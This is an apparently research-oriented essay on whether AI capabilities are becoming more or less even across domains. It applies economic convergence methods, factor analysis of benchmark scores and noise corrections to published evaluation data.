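Developers often don't disclose how much compute they use, so the horizontal positions in such a fit are partly guesses. An error that scales every model's compute by the same factor doesn't change the estimated gap, because it shifts both domains' requirements equally. An error in only the newest models' compute does change it, because those models are the first to reach the milestone in the lagging domain, while older, better-documented models reached it in the leading domain. If outsiders estimate the newest models' compute at a third of its true value, the estimated gap will be about half an order of magnitude too small.

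A more basic problem is that total compute doesn't show what a company trained its model to do. Companies can aim reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, at a particular domain. In Epoch AI's study of acceleration, the measures that sped up were concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on conditions like WeirdML's, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The study also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change.

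If a company uses a small part of its compute to train a model on mathematics practice and the model's score jumps, the compute "needed" for mathematics falls. The gap to computer use then grows, even if computer use would have improved as much with the same practice. A compute gap therefore describes what happened but is poor evidence that one domain is inherently harder. General efficiency rates have a similar weakness. Epoch AI suspects that most of the efficiency gain comes from better training data, and better data for mathematics may do little for computer use.

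Models can also score higher by using more compute on each answer, which training compute doesn't include. Longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months, so Epoch AI could not separate their effects. Crossing dates also depend on compute per answer. METR gave models enough compute on its own software tasks for their performance to level off, but the public leaderboards it used for some other domains mix results from different set-ups.

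Testing domains at different budgets per task can produce an error as large as the lags themselves. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, if a model first reaches a milestone at $100 per task, the same result at $1 should follow two to three years later. Testing mathematics at $100 and computer use at $1 could therefore make computer use appear two to three years behind when the two domains are level, so a crossing date needs a stated budget per task.

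## Do lagging domains improve faster, and does that shrink the spread?

Even if AI's weak domains improve faster than its strong ones, its abilities may not be becoming more even. Economists comparing poor and rich countries found that poor countries can grow faster on average while incomes drift further apart, and that errors in the data can make poor countries seem to grow faster when they don't.

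### Beta-convergence and sigma-convergence

Economists distinguish two kinds of convergence. Beta-convergence means that poorer economies grow faster. Sigma-convergence means that the spread of incomes falls over time, usually measured by the standard deviation of log income per person. *Convergence* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1992) found beta-convergence among the American states, with poorer states closing about 2% of the remaining gap each year. At that rate, closing half the gap takes about 35 years.

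To apply this to AI, we can replace economies with domains and income with a normalised score. Let x be a domain's score this year and x′ its score next year. A simple model is

x′ = a + (1 − β)x + u

Here a is the same for every domain, and u is a random shock that averages zero and has nothing to do with x. A shock might be a new training method that happens to suit one domain. Subtracting x from both sides gives the domain's gain:

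x′ − x = a − βx + u

If β is 0.2, a domain that starts one point lower gains 0.2 points more on average. An analyst can estimate β by plotting each domain's gain against its starting score and fitting a line. The line's slope is −β, so a downward slope indicates catch-up.

### Why catch-up may not shrink the spread

Multiplying every score by 1 − β multiplies their variance (the square of the standard deviation) by (1 − β)². The shocks are unrelated to the scores, so their variance is simply added:

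new variance = (1 − β)² × old variance + shock variance

Suppose β is 0.2, the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the domains start with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new variance is 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.52, so the standard deviation rises to 0.72. The table continues the calculation and adds a second group of domains that starts with a standard deviation of 2.

| Starting spread | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Long run |
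|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.71 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.0 |

Lagging domains catch up at the same rate in both rows, but the spread doubles in one and halves in the other. In the long run, catch-up removes as much variance each year as the shocks add, so the spread stays at 1 even though domains still change places and those at the bottom still gain more than those at the top.

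If β is zero, the shocks make the variance grow every year, and if β is negative, it grows faster still. Beta-convergence is therefore necessary for sigma-convergence but not sufficient, as Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, explain. For any list of domains and any two dates, the exact condition follows from the fact that the later score is the starting score plus the gain. If b is the slope of gains on starting scores, the spread shrinks only when

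−b > variance of gains / (2 × variance of starting scores)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so the spread can shrink only if b is negative. In the first row of the table, the right-hand side is 0.74 and −b is only 0.2, so the spread grows. With the numbers needed for this check, it is simpler to calculate the two spreads directly.

Young and colleagues found that incomes in poorer American counties grew faster between 1970 and 1998, yet the standard deviation of log income across all 3,058 counties studied rose from 0.273 to 0.289. The spread within states rose significantly in 24 states and fell significantly in only two. They suggest that most counties may have been converging while a small group of rich ones pulled away. Similarly, a single leading domain that pulled away from the rest could increase the measured spread of AI capabilities even if most domains were converging.

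Domains may also be approaching different limits. Suppose mathematics and computer use start with equal scores, but current training methods can take mathematics much further. Mathematics then improves faster because it is further below its own limit, and a gap opens. Economists call this conditional convergence, since each economy approaches its own long-run level. Sala-i-Martin's *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis* (1996) finds both conditional convergence at about 2% a year and a widening spread across the world's countries.

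Shocks that hit several domains at once can also distort the slope. Barro and Sala-i-Martin estimated a β of −0.012 a year for American states in the 1920s, meaning that poorer states grew more slowly than richer ones. The estimate became +0.022 once they accounted for each state's mix of industries. In AI, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably gave mathematics and programming a similar shared boost. A slope measured over a period that includes this boost may mostly reflect whether the domains that benefited were ahead or behind at the time.

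### Galton's fallacy

Francis Galton found that tall fathers tended to have sons shorter than themselves, and that tall sons tended to have fathers shorter than themselves. Imperfect correlation between two measurements produces both patterns even when the spread stays the same, so neither pattern shows whether heights were converging or diverging.

In *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, Friedman (1992) argued that economists kept making this mistake. Nearly sixty years earlier, Horace Secrist had grouped businesses by their results in the first year of his data and watched the groups converge. The statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out that the groups would have diverged if Secrist had sorted the businesses by their results in the last year. Friedman tried the same reversal on a chart of 16 industrial countries, which showed that those with low productivity in 1950 grew fastest between then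 and 1979. He found almost no relationship between growth and productivity in 1979, apart from Japan and the United States. Friedman still thought the countries had converged, but on the better evidence that the spread itself had fallen.

Quah (1993), in *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis*, showed that a regression of growth on initial income can have a negative slope even when the distribution of incomes doesn't change. His more direct methods pointed towards divergence.

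Measurement error alone can produce the fallacy. Suppose that true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across domains, that errors have a standard deviation of 5, and that every domain truly improves by the same amount. The measured starting scores have a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, of which true differences account for 80% (a reliability of 0.8). A domain that scores 10 points above average is therefore truly only 8 points above, on average, and the other 2 points are error. That error doesn't carry over to the next measurement, so the domain appears to gain 2 points less than average. Regressing gains on starting scores then gives a slope of −0.2, although no domain is catching up.

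If r is the reliability, and the errors at the two dates are independent, the measured slope is

measured slope = −(1 − r) − rβ

With r at 0.8 and a true β of 0.1, the measured slope is −0.28, nearly three times as steep as the true slope of −0.1. If strong domains are pulling away, with a β of −0.1, the true slope is 0.1 but the measured slope is −0.12, which has the wrong sign.

The measured spread in this example is 11.2 points at both dates, which correctly indicates no convergence. But comparing spreads works only if the errors are equally large at both dates, a qualification Friedman credits to the economist Moses Abramovitz. If better tests cut the standard deviation of the errors from 5 points to 2, the measured spread falls to 10.2 even though the true scores have not changed.

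AI scores have sources of error besides luck on a particular set of questions. METR notes that people deliberately built some visual puzzle benchmarks to be harder for AI than for humans. Such a test understates AI's general visual reasoning ability, and part of the later rise in scores may only correct that. A frontier score is also the highest score any model has reached, so a lucky result stands until another model beats it, and the domain seems to stall in the meantime.

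A partial remedy is to use two benchmarks per domain, one to rank the domains at the start and the other to measure their gains. If the two benchmarks' errors are independent, they can't create false catch-up, although the slope will understate any real catch-up. Bond and Lang similarly used an earlier test to correct children's scores for noise.

### A trial on five AI benchmarks

Epoch AI's scores on five benchmarks can show how the regression behaves on real data. For each benchmark, the table gives the best score among listed models released by the end of 2024 and the best among those released by the end of September 2025. The table is too old and too short to show a current trend.

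| Benchmark | Skill | 2024 | 2025 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | 77% | 87% | 10 | 0.69 | 43% |
| Aider Polyglot | programming | 62% | 85% | 23 | 1.25 | 61% |
| SimpleBench | common sense | 42% | 62% | 20 | 0.81 | 34% |
| VPCT | visual physics | 40% | 66% | 26 | 1.07 | 43% |
| FrontierMath | research-level mathematics | 9% | 25% | 16 | 1.22 | 18% |

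Regressing the point gains on the starting scores gives a slope of −0.06, with a 95% interval from about −0.49 to +0.38, so these five benchmarks are compatible with either rapid catch-up or rapid divergence. The slope changes to −0.31 if only FrontierMath is left out, and to +0.14 if only GPQA Diamond is left out. Young and colleagues had thousands of counties, but a list of AI domains is unlikely to contain more than a few dozen.

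The result also depends on the scale, as it did for the gap between two domains. The next table shows the same regression on log-odds and on the squared score, which is the chance of completing two independent tasks in a row.

| Scale | Slope | Standard deviation, 2024 | Standard deviation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −0.06 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Log-odds | −0.10 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Squared score | +0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

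Economists have less of this trouble because they mostly agree to use the logarithm of income. There is no such agreement about AI scores.

A ceiling at 100% also pushes the slope down. GPQA Diamond could gain at most 23 points after 2024, while FrontierMath could gain 91. If models eliminated half their remaining errors on every benchmark, the slope would be −0.5, and if they reached 100% on every benchmark, it would be −1. We couldn't tell from either slope whether the weaker abilities had improved more. Over the short period in the table, the gains instead follow the S-shape typical of benchmarks, and are largest in the middle of the scale and smaller at both ends.

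The ceiling affects Morris and colleagues' two-test comparison of Gemini models. Regressing the gains in human standard deviations on the starting positions gives a slope of −0.40. But Gemini 2.5 Pro already solved 13.2 of the 15 mathematics problems, so its successor could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations there, while it gained 1.49 in visual reasoning. Even a perfect mathematics score would therefore have given a slope of −0.32. With only two tests, the line passes through both points exactly, so we can't distinguish a tendency to catch up from a one-off shock.

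Finally, the domain with the lowest score is not necessarily the weakest. FrontierMath is at the bottom of the table because its problems are very hard, and mathematics was already one of AI's strengths. A regression that covered the steep rise in FrontierMath scores since 2025 would tend to make mathematics look like a lagging domain catching up, when it was a strong domain getting stronger. To avoid this, the analyst has to put the starting scores on a common scale before deciding which domains are behind.

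### Catch-up among AI developers

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have regressed AI's gains in each domain on its starting level in that domain. The closest is *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), which tests whether developers catch up with their rivals. It follows LM Arena ratings in eight categories, including mathematics, coding and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. The ratings are based on people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

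For 12 developers, Raman and colleagues regressed the improvement at each new release on the developer's previous gap to its best rival in that category. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers, and a check for regression to the mean suggests that noise alone doesn't explain it. The spread also narrowed, with the gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one falling by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026.

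This is good evidence that developers are converging, but it can't show whether weak domains are catching up with strong ones. The regression includes a separate term for each category in each quarter, which removes any progress shared by all developers. If every company improved twice as fast in mathematics as in creative writing, the estimate would be the same. Each category's ratings also have their own arbitrary zero, so they can't show which category is behind. The catch-up among developers is also conditional. Because the regression allows each developer a lasting strength or weakness in each category, developers may be converging toward different levels. Raman and colleagues find some lasting differences, such as Cohere's advantage in creative writing.

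### Trends by domain

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compares successive Gemini and OpenAI models on a battery of cognitive tests and finds large but uneven gains. Its statistical model relates the log-odds of a right answer to the Gemini version, which shows that later versions are better overall. The paper does not test for catch-up, which would require checking whether the gains were larger on the tests where the early versions did worst.

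*Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits trends to the ability scores of 21 language models on ADeLe's demand scales. It combines the scales into ten groups and finds that the best scores rose nearly linearly in almost all of them. The post argues that even if AI's abilities never become more even, the weakest are on track to surpass the best humans. This claim concerns the level of the weakest abilities, which can rise while the spread stays the same or grows.

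Regressing the slopes of those ten trends on their starting levels would bring back Galton's fallacy in another form. If an early score is too low by chance, the fitted line starts too low and also rises too steeply, so the domain seems to catch up. The scores of the strongest models are also less reliable, because the test has no questions above level 5. The same lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) also fits a separate trend to each ability, but its axes have no common unit for comparing gains.

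METR's domains do share a unit, and they show parallel growth. The horizons for software and computer use were doubling at similar rates, so β is about zero when growth is measured in doublings. Computer use improves quickly without catching up. β is negative when the same growth is measured in minutes.

Parallel growth in two domains is weak evidence of a general pattern, and METR's self-driving data show that some domains improve much more slowly. METR says it had too few domains with short horizons to know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. If benchmarks favour fast-improving domains, as METR suspects, the lagging domains least likely to improve are missing from the data, and any regression on the rest will overstate how much lagging domains catch up.

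## Has the general factor in benchmark scores weakened?

Benchmarks from different domains can be correlated without the common scale that measuring catch-up requires. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, and researchers summarise this pattern with a general factor, the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor peaked around 2023 and has weakened since. A general factor describes how models differ from one another and can stay strong while performance in different domains diverges widely, so its weakening does not by itself show that AI is becoming more uneven. The evidence that it has weakened also comes from very few models.

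### From a table of scores to a general factor

The calculation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, which gives six correlations for four benchmarks.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most among the models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. Every standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues of K benchmarks add up to K, and the first component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by K. If every pair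 of benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, then

first eigenvalue = 1 + (K − 1)r

If every pair of four benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 3.4 and the first component explains 85% of the variance. If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, all four eigenvalues are 1 and the first component explains 25%.

In a small sample, even unrelated benchmarks will show some correlation by chance. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, allows for this. The analyst shuffles each benchmark's scores separately, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, and recalculates the eigenvalues. After thousands of shuffles, a component counts as real only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the corresponding shuffled ones. The older Kaiser criterion keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, and tends to keep too many.

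### Why the general factor doesn't measure spread

The next table shows three invented models at an earlier date, and two versions of what might happen later.

| | Mathematics scores | Computer-use scores | Gap between best scores | Correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier date | 40, 50, 60 | 35, 45, 55 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| Later, if the domains drift apart | 80, 85, 90 | 40, 45, 50 | 40 | 1 | 100% |
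| Later, if the models specialise | 70, 80, 90 | 85, 70, 85 | 5 | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, the gap between the domains has grown eightfold, but the general factor is as strong as before. In the third row, the gap hasn't changed, but the factor has disappeared because the two benchmarks are uncorrelated and each accounts for half the variance.

Standardising subtracts each benchmark's mean, which removes any difference in level between the domains before the analysis begins. It is also why the method needs no common unit. A weaker general factor would show that models increasingly specialise, which matters to someone choosing between them, but it wouldn't show that AI as a whole had become more uneven.

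### How strong is the factor?

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models, most of them small, on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge and mathematics. They had started with 3,862 models and removed those that seemed to be near copies of others. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking different mental tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

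That percentage comes from factor analysis, which separates the variation tests share from the variation specific to each one. Ilić and Gignac also included a second factor for knowledge and reading, which accounted for some of the shared variation. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component must account for at least 75% of the total variation. Krakauer calls the 77% first component in his own data comparable to their 66%, but the two figures measure different things.

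The tests were also quite similar. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection of exam questions, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. None tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have made the general factor look stronger than it would on a broader set of tests.

The factor looks weaker on more varied and recent tests. Epoch AI's "Claudiness" analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from those of similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive weights of similar size on its main benchmarks. The second was on the borderline of what chance could produce. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the name.

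Benchmarks in the same domain rank models only modestly more alike than benchmarks in different domains. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores are missing, so his main comparison over time uses the 22 models with scores on all four of MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programs). He divides these models into four periods. The last column of the table corrects an apparent error in the second eigenvalues.

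| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, reported | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer thinks the factor was strongest while every company was scaling up the same kind of model, and weakened as companies specialised and reasoning models arrived. The second eigenvalue was above 1 in the first and last periods, which he takes as a sign of a second factor, though he says there is too little data to confirm it.

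The second eigenvalue reported for the first period, 1.24, can't be right. The four eigenvalues must add up to 4. If the first component has 79% of the variance, its eigenvalue is 3.16, which leaves only 0.84 for the other three. The software probably divided by the number of models, n, when standardising the scores and by n − 1 when calculating the eigenvalues. This would multiply every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three models. The corrected values match those in Krakauer's appendix for the two periods it covers.

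The error doesn't affect the shares, because it inflates all the eigenvalues in a period by the same proportion. But correcting it removes the evidence of a second factor in the first period. In the last period the second eigenvalue is still above 1 after the correction, but with four models this is weak evidence of a second factor. If scores follow a normal curve, the correlation between two unrelated benchmarks across four models is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. The first component of four unrelated benchmarks would then account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, and for about 72% with only three models. The reported 64% and 79% are close to these values, so they are little help in judging how strong the factor was at the beginning and end of the timeline.

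In an appendix, Krakauer applies parallel analysis to the two middle periods. In both, the first component is well above the threshold for keeping it, while the second is far below, with eigenvalues of 0.24 and 0.42 against thresholds of about 1.5. He could not test the last period because four models are too few for four benchmarks.

The remaining decline is between the two middle periods, from 92% to 80%. On a set of five benchmarks that adds GPQA Diamond's science questions, the share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. The appendix tests each period against chance but doesn't test the difference between them. For a single pair of benchmarks, a drop in correlation from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven is less than one standard error. Averaging over six pairs reduces the error only a little, because the same few models appear in all of them.

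Krakauer also reports that the direction of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees, changing the weights of the benchmarks, when the model DeepSeek V3 entered the data. But removing that one model from the full set turns the direction by 5.6 degrees, so most of the change may reflect a single unusual model.

Krakauer also argues for specialisation by removing the first component and correlating what remains. On the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, removing the first component itself produces negative correlations. When the component weights all the benchmarks about equally, as it does here, what remains of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. If all five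 benchmarks were equally correlated with one another, the remaining correlations would be exactly −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not models faced any trade-off.

The differences between pairs may still be informative. After the removal, the correlation was +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. This suggests two loose groups, one of hard reasoning problems and one of more routine procedures.

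### How the choice of models changes the factor

Pooling models from different years makes the general factor look stronger. Suppose that in 2023 one model scores 30 in mathematics and 20 in coding, while another scores 20 and 30. In 2025, the first model's successor scores 90 and 80, and the second's scores 80 and 90. The correlation between mathematics and coding is −1 in each year, because the models specialise. Across all four models it is 0.95, and the first component accounts for 97% of the variance, mostly because the later models are better at both subjects.

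In real data, newer models do tend to be more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models. Epoch AI suggests this trend partly explains the high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ.

In Krakauer's data, the first component accounts for 93% of the variance across all 22 models, slightly more than the 92% in the strongest single period. He subtracted a straight-line trend in release date from each benchmark's scores, which lowered the share to 81%. On the five benchmarks, the share fell from 90% to 77%. All the correlations remained positive, so models that were better than expected for their date on one test also tended to be better than expected on the others.

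Pooling large and small models has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) studied 19 reasoning and language tasks on a leaderboard of open models. Removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.7 (62% of the total) to 9.3 (49%).

A narrow range of models has the opposite effect. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability, with variance v across models, and an independent part specific to the test, with variance s. The correlation between two tests is then

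r = v / (v + s)

If v is 9 and s is 1, the correlation is 0.90. If a later group of models differs less in general ability, so that v falls to 2.7, the correlation drops to 0.73 even though no model has become more specialised. This drop is as large as the one between Krakauer's two middle periods, and it requires the standard deviation of general ability to shrink by only 45%.

A narrower range of ability among the models could explain much of the decline. The earlier of the two periods included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models Krakauer compared on five benchmarks, and GPT-4, which was more than halfway from Llama 2 to the strongest model. By the next period, the average score had risen from 59% to 80%, so the ceilings of the tests left less room for models to differ. Krakauer argues that the decline must reflect real differences between models because those within a period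 were released only months apart, but the earlier period lasted 13 months. A better comparison would use larger groups of models with the same range of ability and benchmarks far from their ceilings, and would estimate the uncertainty in the difference.

### Factor studies of 2026

The best evidence on recent models is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses scores that the testing company Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The scores are more consistent than a collection from different companies' reports because one organisation ran all the tests in the same way. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each of which is a model at a particular reasoning setting.

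The first component accounts for 79.4% of the variance. Its eigenvalue is 9.53, against a parallel-analysis threshold of 1.79, while the second eigenvalue is 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. A strong general factor therefore still existed well after reasoning models had arrived. This doesn't rule out a decline in its strength, since earlier studies used different tests and a different range of models.

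Zhu also removed the effect of release date. The first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. If even 96 configurations leave this much uncertainty, comparisons between groups of seven or eight models can't establish a trend.

Smaller dimensions can help predict scores even when one factor dominates. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of economically valuable work, such as professional documents and customer service, each from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variance in the scores left out, while three factors explained 81%. This small improvement was statistically distinguishable from zero with linear prediction methods, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. Parallel analysis had kept only one factor, so a dimension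 that fails that test can still improve predictions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) reached a similar result in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They hid some of the scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and could predict them better with two dimensions than with one or three. The first ranks models by overall strength, and the second separates long-document and coding tests from web search and competition mathematics. In parts of the table with no missing scores, the first dimension accounted for 78% to 90% of the variance, though one of those parts had only six models.

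Other studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) finds one that accounts for 81.5% across 83 models and six kinds of creative task. None of these studies repeats the same analysis on comparable groups of models over time, so we can't infer a trend from their percentages.

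The number of factors is no better an indicator, because it depends on the tests and on the rule for keeping factors. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three factors to 5,055 models' answers to 858 questions, while Kearns's parallel analysis of 19 tasks supports five. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Zhu, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using the Kaiser criterion and a threshold for total variance explained. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to sets of tests too narrow to cover the relevant abilities.

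Adding more models doesn't always help. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from an open leaderboard and found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark described the answers well. But they warn that many of the entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few originals. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are and gives the most-copied families too much influence.

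### A deep factor or a contingent one

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and when they do, the model improves at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. They rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve every ability.

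Correlations between ordinary benchmarks would be much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat stronger evidence, but developers might spend this money even if training on one kind of task greatly improved performance on others.

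Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks they have not seen in training. If scores still follow the general factor, that favours the deep explanation, because developers would not have invested in that ability separately. However, outsiders don't know what a model's training included. Benchmarks also attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, so the well-known unusual tests may be a biased selection. Developers could run a more direct test by training copies of one model on different domains and measuring how much each copy improves in the others.

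*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* includes something close to Epoch AI's proposed test. Ten models took a test based on Raven's matrices, visual puzzles that psychologists use to measure reasoning. Scores on the multiple-choice image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, which fits the contingent explanation, but with ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The average score across all the study's tests, which also covered working memory and switching between rules, had a correlation of 0.86 with the same benchmarks.

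The two explanations differ in what they imply for the spread between domains. If the factor is deep, progress in mathematics should also bring some progress in weak domains, though those domains could remain far behind. If it is contingent, a domain improves only when developers invest in it. A domain that all developers neglected would fall further behind, even if the general factor stayed as strong.

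## How much of the measured spread is noise?

Even if AI were equally good in every domain, its benchmark scores would differ by chance, because each test contains a limited sample of questions. On average, this noise makes the measured spread larger than the true one. The noise is small compared with the largest differences between domains, but often larger than the changes in spread that people argue about.

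### Subtracting the error variance

Let θ be a domain's true score, meaning the score AI would get on an endless supply of similar questions. The observed score is x = θ + e, where e is the error. If the errors average zero, are independent of one another and have nothing to do with the true scores, the variances add:

observed variance = true variance + average error variance

The standard error is the typical size of e. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and each has a standard error of 4, the observed variance is 9 + 16 = 25, so the spread appears to be 5 points. To correct for noise, we subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance and take the square root. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero. (The variance here divides by n − 1 instead of n, so that the equation holds on average for a short list.)

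Researchers who pool the results of many medical trials have the same problem, since trials differ partly by chance. Their random-effects estimate gives each result a weight w = 1/SE², so precise results count for more. With x̄ as the weighted mean, they calculate

Q = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

If all n true scores are equal, Q averages n − 1 and follows a chi-squared distribution, so a value above that distribution's 95th percentile is evidence of true spread. Each unit of true variance adds Σw − Σw²/Σw to the average value of Q, which gives the estimate

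true variance = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

The next table applies this to four invented domains.

| Domain | Questions | Score | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 500 | 70% | 2.0 | 0.238 |
| Science | 198 | 62% | 3.4 | 0.084 |
| Computer use | 100 | 58% | 4.9 | 0.041 |
| Mathematics | 30 | 50% | 9.1 | 0.012 |

Q is 10.8, above the threshold of 7.8 for four domains, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the spread. The observed standard deviation is 8.3 points. The random-effects estimate of the true standard deviation is 6.3, and simple subtraction gives 6.2. The two estimates can differ by more than this, because subtraction counts every domain equally while the random-effects estimate depends mostly on domains with large tests.

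A low Q doesn't show that domains are equal. With ten domains, a true spread of 3 points and standard errors of 4, Q would typically be about 14, below the threshold of 16.9. Detecting that spread about half the time would take about 22 domains.

Real differences between benchmarks are often much larger than the noise in their scores. Scores on the five Epoch AI benchmarks used to test for catch-up had a standard deviation of 22.9 points in 2024. If each score had a standard error of 4 points, correcting for noise would lower this only to 22.5. But the standard deviation of five such scores would itself have a standard error of about 4/√5, or 1.8 points, so its fall to 22.3 in 2025 could easily be due to chance.

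### Standard errors by test size and scale

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set. For n independent questions marked right or wrong, a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In log-odds, the standard error is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)), because a small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much.

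| Questions | Points, at 50% | Points, at 95% | Log-odds, at 50% | Log-odds, at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 198 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A year's two AIME contests have 30 problems between them, GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks.

Near the ceiling, noise shrinks in percentage points but grows in log-odds. Suppose AI is equally good in every domain, each domain has a 198-question test, and the true score rises from 50% to 95% everywhere. The true spread stays at zero, but the measured spread will fall from about 3.6 to 1.5 percentage points, or rise from about 0.14 to 0.33 in log-odds.

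Changing the size of the tests can also create a false trend in the spread. If the true spread stays at 5 points and scores are near 50%, replacing 500-question tests with 30-question ones raises the measured spread from 5.5 points to 10.4. This is a realistic risk because long tasks are expensive to build, so newer benchmarks of them may be small. Analysts should therefore correct each date's spread using that date's standard errors.

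The formula gives standard errors that are too small when questions come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may miss several questions at once. Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore measure a model's reading ability about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would.

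### Repeated runs, training checkpoints and scaffolds

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Running the test several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two runs then cut the error variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. On a 198-question test with the same spread, the standard error falls from 3.6 percentage points with one run to 2.5 with four, and can never go below 2.1.

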